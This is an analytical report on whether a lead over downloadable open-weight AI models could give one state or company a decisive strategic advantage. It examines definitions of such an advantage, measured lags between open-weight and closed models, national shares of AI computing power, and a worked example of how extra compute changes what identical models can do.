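# Whether a lead over public AI models could give one state or company a decisive strategic advantage

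## What is a decisive strategic advantage, and what counts as a lead in AI?

A decisive strategic advantage is one large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, whatever they do in response. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that far exceeds human ability. The term is now standard in debates about whether one state or company could use advanced AI to impose its will on everyone else. Some people who take that prospect seriously want the United States to race ahead, while others want every state to agree to stop.

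Anyone can now download capable AI models, and these trail the best ones by some months. If everyone has these models, they would seem to give no one an advantage. Only a lead over them would then be dangerous, and limits on training could prevent that lead. Whether this argument holds depends on what "decisive" means and on what the leader is ahead of.

### Bostrom's definition

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, quotes Bostrom's original definition of a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it [the holder] to achieve complete world domination". Armies, factories and allies therefore count as well as inventions. A state that can annihilate its rival but would perish in the exchange does not meet the definition, because domination requires more than destruction. The EA Forum's entry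 *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that whether an advantage is decisive depends on the holder's situation. A technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

World domination is a vague standard. Bostrom connects it with a singleton, which *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) defines as a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the highest level. A global dictatorship would qualify, and so would a world government that answers to everyone. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a standard that is easier to check. An actor has the advantage if it can, acting alone, stop all others from developing stronger technology than it has while it continues to develop its own. It must also plausibly have the political will to do so. Pimpale reasons that an actor that does this will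 eventually dominate, even if it controls little at the start.

The clause about political will departs from Bostrom, who separates having an advantage from being willing to use it. Pimpale's example is a bioweapon that kills 99% of humanity and spares a chosen few, which a terrorist group might use but a democracy would not. According to Pimpale, only the United States had both practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s. Senior officers argued for a preventive war before that changed. Eisenhower refused: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." If the American arsenal was powerful enough, the United States had a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense and declined to use it, but by Pimpale's test it never had one. Ability seems better to track, since governments change and rivals must plan around what a state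 could do as well as what it intends.

### An edge, superiority and dominance

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from using one word, "decisive", for advantages of very different size.

The smallest advantage is an edge. Its holder does some things better for a while, but rivals can buy or copy the capability, or wait for the lead to pass. Sytsma calls this first-mover advantage, an initial and time-limited lead in AI capability, deployment or infrastructure. For example, an intelligence service might find software flaws some weeks before its targets can repair them. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that the cybersecurity capabilities of his company's Claude Mythos Preview had proved that AI models are tools of national strategic consequence. That is good evidence that AI can give its holder an edge, which is far short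 of domination.

Superiority means that the holder would probably win a fight or dictate better terms, but would suffer losses against a rival that can still resist, retaliate or recover. In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, written at the think tank Convergence Analysis, Mateusz imagines a United States that could eventually defeat all the BRICS countries, a bloc that includes China and Russia, but would take sizeable losses. The essay also cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents by every measure but, in Mateusz's judgement, failed outright. Iraq fits the pattern only in part, because American forces removed the government they had set out to remove but could not control what followed without intolerable losses.

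Dominance is superiority over rivals who can neither deter its holder by threatening retaliation nor catch up later. Only dominance satisfies Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage. It is very hard to achieve against a nuclear-armed state, because the holder would have to defeat that state's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. Sytsma proposes one way dominance might last, a "decisive economic advantage", in which an economic lead reinforces itself until the follower can no longer catch up.

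The 1991 Gulf War shows how easily military superiority can be mistaken for dominance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, uses the war in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), to illustrate the value of a 20-to-30-year lead in military technology. The American-led coalition destroyed Iraq's army, then the fourth-largest in the world, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner calls the technological difference "utterly and completely decisive", and on the battlefield it was. But Saddam Hussein's government stayed in power for another twelve years, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Aschenbrenner also claims that AI could bring dominance, including the power to disarm a nuclear rival, but the Gulf War doesn't support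 that further claim.

In an earlier essay, Amodei used the phrase "robust military superiority", which Mateusz treats as another name for Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage". Taken literally, Amodei's phrase describes a lesser advantage, at least while the weaker side can still retaliate with missile submarines at sea.

### Models, weights and computing power

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers called weights or parameters. During training, a developer runs the network on huge quantities of text and practice tasks and adjusts the numbers until it performs well. This takes thousands of specialised chips, often for months. Running the finished model is called inference, and it needs chips too. The computing power used for training or inference is called compute. Each extra copy of a model, and each extra minute a copy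 spends on a problem, uses more compute, so the compute available for inference limits how much work an owner can get out of a model, however good it is.

The weights are a file that costs almost nothing to copy. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access, which lets it refuse customers or cut them off. Or it can publish the file as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify, and which the developer cannot recall.

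Publishing a model's weights gives others its capabilities as of a certain date, but not the chips, data or staff that would produce the next model. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei similarly writes that countries with large datacentres could run frontier AI at scale without being able to advance the frontier.

Training costs partly explain why followers trail the leader but do not fall hopelessly behind. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) gives a stylised example in which a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. Each further step costs ten times as much as the last. But better methods and hardware keep lowering the cost of any given level, by a factor of roughly four a year on Amodei's guess at the time. At that rate, a level that costs $100 million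 today would cost $25 million in a year and about $6 million in two.

Suppose a follower knows the same methods as the leader but can spend only 1/*k* as much. It reaches each level log *k* / log 4 years after the leader. With a quarter of the leader's budget the delay is one year, and with a tenth it is about twenty months. Meanwhile the leader puts its own savings into a smarter model, so it has already passed each level by the time the follower gets there.

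These numbers only illustrate the mechanism. Real followers can also take shortcuts, such as stealing the weights or using distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic says that Chinese models are close to American ones because of talent, loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation of American models. Anthropic sells the kind of model that others distil, so it has a commercial interest in that explanation. Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first holder to others, whether by release, imitation, distillation or theft.

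### What a leader is ahead of

The public frontier is the capability of the best open-weight models at a given date. Chinese developers currently set it. Amazon released the weights of Ergo, an American entrant, on December 1, 2026.

The closed frontier is the capability of the best models that customers can use but not download, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic introduced in November 2026. A closed model can still be widely shared, since firms and officials in many countries may subscribe to it, but the company or the government that regulates it can withdraw their access.

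The internal frontier, the capability of the best models that developers have not released, lies beyond both. Outsiders know least about it. It exists because, as Amodei explains in a 2025 essay, AI companies own many more chips than they need to train the models they advertise, and they use the rest for research and sometimes for larger models that are not yet ready.

In this report, a lead is the gap between one actor's best model and the best public models. The actor's best model may be internal, so comparing released products can understate the lead. A related measure is the lag, the number of months an open-weight model takes to reach a given level of capability after a closed model does.

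The faster models improve, the larger the capability gap a six-month lead represents. Aschenbrenner writes that if AI systems begin to automate AI research, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones, and so "a lead of mere months could be decisive". A lag measured while AI progresses at its ordinary pace would not settle whether he is right.

A state or company can also be ahead of the public frontier without being ahead of every rival. Amodei's 2025 essay contrasts a unipolar world, in which only the United States and its allies have very powerful models, with a bipolar one, in which China has them too. In the bipolar world, both powers could be far ahead of any model the public can download, but neither would be ahead of the other.

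### The argument under test

With these terms the case for training limits as a safeguard against domination comes down to three premises:

1. Models that everyone can download give no state a one-sided edge.
2. A decisive strategic advantage from AI therefore needs a lead beyond the public frontier.
3. Training restraint, meaning an agreed or imposed limit on training models beyond some capability or amount of computing, prevents such a lead.

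If all three are true, no state or company can gain a decisive advantage through AI while the restraint holds.

Bostrom made an early version of the argument that sharing puts AI developers on a more equal footing in 2017. If all developers have the same algorithms, or even the same source code, he argued, they differ mainly in computation and data. More actors can then use AI near the state of the art, and a single developer is less likely to monopolise the benefits. He was writing about published code and research. Publishing a model's weights equalises further, because recipients do not have to pay for the training, but access to the chips that run the model remains unequal.

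This bears on the "therefore" in the second premise, which is justified only if advantage comes from having the better model. Two states might run identical weights, but one might have ten times as many chips and a larger arms industry to build the resulting designs. Amodei makes the same point about his bipolar world, where China might take a commanding lead even at parity in AI by directing more talent, capital and attention to military uses. The premise also makes a lead necessary but not sufficient, so one can accept it and still doubt that any realistic lead would be enough.

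*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the fullest form of restraint. States would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work, and could then use it to halt frontier development internationally. Barnett and Scher are concerned chiefly with loss of control over AI, and secondarily with preventing one state's dominance. Aschenbrenner thinks such agreements would fail because breakout (leaving or secretly violating them to get ahead) is too easy and too tempting.

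### Who thinks a lead could be decisive

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a camp of experts who hold the "dominance doctrine". They expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over all others. They reason that AI that can do AI research would widen its owner's lead, and that the owner would then use that lead to build weapons and defences that nobody else can match.

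Aschenbrenner states this view most plainly, writing that a couple of years' lead on superintelligence "would mean complete dominance". Amodei is more cautious, writing that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage", and that only those with comparable AI will be able to defend themselves against a state with powerful AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Amadori and colleagues also quote, liken a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They expect rivals to sabotage any attempt to gain sole possession before it succeeds, and they do not conclude that anyone should try.

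Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" agree that the technology would be that powerful but deny that its makers could control it, so no state would hold the advantage. Adherents of what Amadori and colleagues call the "replacement doctrine" doubt that it would be that powerful. They expect AI to take over much human work without giving any one actor the military means to defeat the rest.

Mateusz makes a narrower argument, leaving open that AI could in principle confer a decisive advantage but disputing that the United States can get one over China soon enough to justify a race. Pimpale lists practical objections: a new weapon needs energy, materials and physical experiments as well as intelligence, armed forces must learn to use it, its target may still retaliate, and secrets leak. Pimpale also argues that the odds depend on how fast AI improves. An AI that went from human level to far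 beyond it within days would leave every competitor behind. If that progress takes months or years, as Pimpale expects with current methods, several projects may be making it at the same time.

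## How far ahead of downloadable models are the leading developers?

By one measure, the best open-weight model was three months behind the best closed model on December 3, 2026. In most other measurements from 2026, the gap was between four and eight months. All of these measurements leave out unreleased models, which probably add some months to the lead.

### How to calculate a lag

Researchers measure the lag using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that many models attempt, or an index that combines several benchmarks into one score. They find the earliest closed model that scored at least as well as a given open-weight model. The lag is the time between the two models' releases.

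Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag as the number of days since a closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337 on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, on November 4, 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach that level, 64 days before Kimi's release. No better open-weight model had appeared by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The leading closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

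The lag grows between open-weight releases and drops at each one. If a new open-weight leader arrives every *T* months and is *a* months behind at release, the lag averages *a* + *T*/2 and peaks at *a* + *T*. Release-day figures therefore show the lag at its lowest. Raschka's include 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at release.

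Uncertainty in benchmark scores can also change the estimated lag by months. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). The lag is eight months if measured from GPT-5's release and five if measured from Gemini 3 Pro's. But Epoch's margin of error for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, so it may be as good as Gemini 3 Pro or a newer model.

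Epoch resolves this uncertainty in favor of open-weight models when it measures their lag. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It re-estimates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts the open-weight model as matching the other if it scores higher in at least 5% of them. By this rule, the lag averaged four months from January to May 2026. It would have averaged six months if Epoch had required the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate.

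### General capability and cyber capability

Epoch AI's earlier analysis put the average lag from January 2023 to October 2025 at three months, or about 7 index points. In early 2026, the lag was four months, or 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. These increases are too small to establish that the lead was growing. The 8-point gap roughly equals the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so converting points to time using that pair gives about twice Epoch's four-month estimate.

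The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finds longer lags using its own tests. It put DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model from April 2026, eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). Two months later the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

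Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind closed models. It uses data from METR, an organisation that rates software tasks by how long they take a person. Closed models could finish tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could, and the task length closed models could handle had been doubling every 5.5 months. At that rate, a 1.74-fold increase takes 5.5 × log₂ 1.74, or about 4.4 months.

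Governments watch cyber capability most closely, because an open-weight model cannot be recalled once it is released. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives more weight to the short tasks, because it has many of them and few simulated networks. Its unpublished tests from 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

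By October 2026, GLM-5.3 had replaced GLM-5.2 as the strongest open-weight model for cyber work. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with closed models on a cyber-only version of Epoch's index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar gap of about seven months on an unrelated test of visual reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture.

| Measurement | Open-weight models | Lag in months |
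|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | average, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, general index | average, January to May 2026 | 4 (6 on the stricter rule) |
| CAISI, general, via Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI, general | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 |
| Raschka, general index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 3, 2026 | 3 |
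| AISI, cyber | models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, cyber | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, cyber | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the gap vary partly because they use different counting rules and partly because they use different tests. Across 17 benchmarks in the first half of 2026, open-weight models trailed the leading models by roughly four to six months when the questions were public and eight to ten months when they were private. The most likely reason is that developers tune their models to the public tests. They can build practice tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, and a model's training data may include the questions themselves.

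CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of repairing software, the model scored 75% against GPT-5.5's 81%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite a software tool in another programming language, it scored 42% against 78%. Tuning may not fully explain why the gap is so much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, an older test on which every strong model now does well, leaving little room for a gap. The school-level mathematics tests in CAISI's set leave almost no room, since GLM-5.2 and its American rivals all scored above 94%.

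Private tests can also understate the abilities of open-weight models. Testers often use outside companies to host these models to keep the questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower a model's scores. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and still found a wide gap on PortBench. Foreign ministries and armies don't work on benchmark questions, so I would trust the private tests more for judging a strategic lead.

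Researchers also disagree about the trend. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading model of each. They find that the time halved from era to era, with OpenAI's o1-preview matched in 8.5 months and Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8. But three eras provide only three data points, and the result depends on which model is chosen to start each era. Matching GPT-5.2, the other candidate for the latest era, took six months.

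Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, shows how misleading a single index can be. In June 2026 he extended the trend on Artificial Analysis's headline index, which put the lag at zero on December 3, 2026. He doubted this result because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On December 3, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index from the same firm.

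### Kimi K3 and fast catch-up

Kimi K3, which Moonshot put online on July 16, 2026, and then released as open weights, unsettled expectations more than any other model. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in Artificial Analysis's ranking and trailed only the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The same article quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month Chinese lag. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the model was at least four months behind, and more probably six.

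Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* compares K3 with Amodei's remark ten weeks earlier that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. The comparison is unfair to Amodei, because K3 had caught up in other capabilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web code. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

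K3 did finish the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security firm Irregular likewise finds that K3 is limited more by unreliability over long operations than by gaps in its knowledge of cybersecurity.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four weeks later, on August 14. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write for Anthropic that the model can build complete exploits by itself, as Claude Mythos Preview could. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April and restricted it to trusted defenders to give them a head start, which by this account lasted about four months. Barry's figure of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 looks longer because the summary by Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, counts back from October, when the model was already two months old.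 The two accounts roughly agree, and both put the lag at or below the bottom of Amodei's range.

### The internal frontier

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Retraction Watch reported that month, in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, that they contained solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them with little human guidance.

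OpenAI was therefore already using a capability that nobody could buy from it or download. It is impossible to say how many months ahead the model was, because outsiders cannot run it on the tests used to place other models on an index. Its results in mathematics may also overstate its ability in other fields. Computers can check many proofs, so a developer can automatically reward a model for correct work, but few military or political problems can be checked this way.

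Release delays give a rough idea of how large the hidden part of the lead is. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after finishing its training. They also estimate that Claude Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the release of Claude Fable 5. A developer's lead over the public frontier is the lag plus this delay, so a lag of three to six months and a delay of four to seven months would give a lead of seven to 13 months.

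The upper end is probably out of date because it is based on GPT-4, which came out when leading developers released a new model every seven months on average. During the agentic era, which Cloutier and colleagues date from late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together released one every 51 days. The sum also measures the lead over the public, not over Moonshot or Z.ai, which have unreleased models of their own.

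### What sets the lag

Downloadable models lag the leaders by much less than differences in money and chips alone would suggest. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. If costs fall at the rate Amodei guessed, a follower with an eleventh of the budget would need about 21 months to catch up. K2.5 came within two index points of GPT-5 in less than six months, so followers evidently have cheaper ways to catch up than waiting for costs to fall.

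One way for followers to catch up is to learn which research idea worked and concentrate on it, whereas the leader had to find it among many. According to Cloutier and colleagues, every major laboratory was already publishing research on models that reason at length before answering when OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent model trained to do so. DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview's index score 130 days after o1-preview's release.

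Only people who could have done the original work can use such clues. CAISI notes that researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019 and released its first GLM model in March 2021, well before ChatGPT. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, so an experienced team can stay within months of far richer companies.

Distillation saves more work, because the stronger model supplies worked answers for the weaker one to imitate. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused K3's developer, Moonshot, of distilling Anthropic's models, and suggests that K3's weak cyber results fit the accusation. This is plausible, because closed models refuse many requests for help with cyberattacks and so provide few examples to imitate. But K3 may also be weak at hacking because Moonshot concentrated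 on other things. A rival cannot query a model that its developer uses only internally, so it cannot distill that model without stealing its answers.

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, thinks the focus on distillation obscures another shortcut, which is to buy older training environments. Models now learn much of their skill in these simulated workplaces, where they attempt tasks and receive grades. Leading American developers pay very large sums for new environments, and followers later buy the same ones at a steep discount. Lambert expects open-weight models to struggle more as frontier development moves into law, accounting and healthcare, where useful data is private.

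Limited access to chips still constrains developers trailing the leaders. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Chinese developers made up part of the shortfall by renting American chips in datacentres abroad. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a licence for advanced chips in datacentres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

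Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). If Moonshot alone set the public frontier and each new model arrived three months behind, moving from a release every six months to one every twelve would raise the average lag from six months to nine and the peak from nine to fifteen, by the sawtooth formula. Other developers' releases would fill some of the gaps, but the Chinese developers among them would face the same shortage.

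Developers short of chips can still improve the models they have. Z.ai says it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the later stage in which a model practises particular kinds of task ("Scaling post-training is all we did", announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Post-training needs chips too, but it let Z.ai greatly improve its model's cyber capability in two months without training a new base model.

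The lag also depends on whether a few companies keep publishing their models' weights. The Chinese company Alibaba sells access to Qwen3-Max but does not publish the weights. If Moonshot and Z.ai did the same, progress in downloadable models would stall even though China's best models had got no worse.

### Why a gap in months is not a gap in power

The same lag is a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. In Mozilla's data, downloadable models lag by 4.4 months, which means the leading models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long. If task length doubled every two months instead of every 5.5, the same lag would mean tasks 4.6 times as long.

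Index points are also hard to interpret because the practical value of a given gap depends on the task. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If the weaker model solves a certain kind of task 99% of the time, the stronger one solves it 99.9% of the time, a difference most users would never notice. If the weaker model succeeds 50% of the time, the stronger one succeeds 91% of the time, and if the weaker model succeeds 1% of the time, the stronger one succeeds about 9% of the time. The same gap can therefore be trivial for routine office work but very important for an operation that has to succeed at the first attempt.

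An average can also hide a model's weakness in the one ability that matters. In Mozilla's comparison, Kimi K3 led in website design and matched the best closed model at operating a computer through typed commands, but it could not complete a single full exploit of the browser flaws. An intelligence service would care far more about the exploit result than about K3's overall rank.

A follower's existing capabilities also matter. In a controlled test in October 2026, Epoch gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A closed model that can do the same for less gives its owner little extra power over those users, but one that can find and repair the flaws first could prevent everyone else from using the attack.

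## Do states with the same model have the same power?

Two states that download the same weights get identical models, but they will not be able to do the same things with them. One may have the chips to run more copies, better private data to give them, or an army that changes its methods faster. The premise that downloadable models give no state a one-sided advantage is therefore false if taken literally. The weaker claim that the model itself gives no state an advantage over others that have it, and that no supplier can take it back, is easier to defend.

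### What it takes to run a very large open model

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out chips. The published file is 1.56 terabytes, and it has to fit in the chips' fast memory along with the text the model is working on. The newest AI chips have 288 gigabytes of this memory each, so a server with eight of them has enough, at about 2.3 terabytes. The chipmaker AMD has published instructions for running K3 on one such server.

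Spheron advertises eight suitable Nvidia chips for about $46.72 an hour, or roughly $409,000 for a year of continuous use. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, which would cost $3.3 million a year at the same price. Almost any government and many companies can afford that.

Heavy use of K3 is much more expensive. A server can handle many requests at once, but a state might need thousands of servers to check all the software its ministries, banks and power companies use. A thousand servers would cost about $409 million a year at Spheron's price, assuming the state could find someone to rent it 8,000 advanced chips.

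### National shares of computing power

The United States has 72% of the AI computing power acquired since 2022, about seven times China's share, even counting the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the American share for the first half of 2026 at 78%. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but a much lower share of performance because it relies on weaker chips.

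Counting by owner makes the gap look larger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned over 70%. Google alone owned about 25%. This count leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips smuggled into China. Epoch's median estimate of the smuggled chips is equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s, about a third of China's total, though the true number could be as low as 290,000 or as high as 1.6 million.

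ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* concludes that China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI computing power, including rented and smuggled chips. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) quotes Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who gives China a much higher share, 21%, and the United States 46%. Wu was apparently counting computing capacity of all kinds, so his figures are less relevant to AI. A ratio of six or seven to one seems the most credible.

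The largest sites differ even more. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that Huawei's flagship AI datacentre has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Liang (2026) reports in the trade newspaper DigiTimes that China has only three of the top 60 AI datacentres. But site size matters more for training than for inference. Copies of a finished model hardly need to exchange data, so a state can spread them over many small datacentres.

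Shares of raw computing power may also understate the inequality in inference. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do nearly 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. States that cannot buy newer chips miss out on whatever part of the improvement comes from those chips.

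Electricity could narrow the American lead. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or roughly 2% of US GDP, but calls the country's lead fragile because of limited grid capacity and slow permitting. China has several times the generating capacity of the United States (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*) but is short of chips. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

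### A worked example with twenty times the compute

Two hypothetical states, North and South, run the same open-weight model. North can run 200,000 copies at once and South 10,000. All the numbers in this example are invented, and the 20-to-1 ratio is about three times the real one between the United States and China.

| Task | South | North |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding, within an hour, a flaw that one attempt in 100 reveals | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
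| Chance of finding, within an hour, a flaw that one attempt in a million reveals | 1% | 18% |
| Cyber campaigns at one time, at 50 copies each | 200 | 4,000 |
| Time for 1,000 one-minute steps, each depending on the last | 17 hours | 17 hours |
| Time to design, build and test a weapon | 40 months | 30.5 months |

Extra copies help most with parallel search. If each copy makes one attempt an hour and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* copies succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Both states find easy flaws right away. For flaws that a single copy would very rarely find, the chance is almost proportional to *n*, so North is nearly twenty times as likely to succeed in any given hour.

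If both keep searching for the one-in-a-million flaw, North can expect to find it after five hours and South after 100, so North's extra chips give it a lead of about four days. For a one-in-a-billion flaw, North would need seven months and South eleven years. A large enough advantage in compute can have the same effect as a better model.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which favors North. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so 200,000 attempts may include few approaches that 10,000 would not. If the model cannot solve a problem at all, *p* is zero and adding copies will not help.

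Searching also works only if someone can recognise a success. An attack program can be tested by checking whether it lets an intruder in. But if North asks 200,000 copies whether a rival will back down in a crisis, it has no such test for choosing among their answers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a growing gap between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers, and running more copies would have produced more papers of the same quality.

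Mass cyber operations scale almost directly with the number of copies until the attacker runs out of targets. If only 200 foreign networks are worth attacking, South can attack all of them at once, and the 3,800 additional campaigns North could run would add little. But North can use its spare copies to check its own software and watch its networks, so South's attacks would meet far more defenders than North's would.

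Extra copies do not speed up work in which each step depends on the last. They do not speed up the weapon much either, because in this example only ten of the 40 months are design work that copies can share. North cuts those ten months to half a month but still needs 30 months to build and test, so it finishes only 24% sooner.

South can also reserve its copies for the most valuable jobs. Suppose the second most valuable use of a copy is worth half as much as the best, the third a third as much, and so on. North's twentyfold advantage then gives it only about 31% more total value. This assumption is reasonable for an economy with a few very profitable uses and many marginal ones, but it fits poorly in a direct contest, where an attacker's gain depends on how much the defender has.

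### Data, people and factories

Anyone can download the weights, but not the private information that makes a model useful for a particular job. Adamson and colleagues note that Chinese developers have the same access to public internet data as American ones. States don't have equal access to intelligence files, sonar recordings and factory logs. A state that has already mapped a rival's computer networks can give the map to its model, while a state without a map must use its copies of the model to search for the same information.

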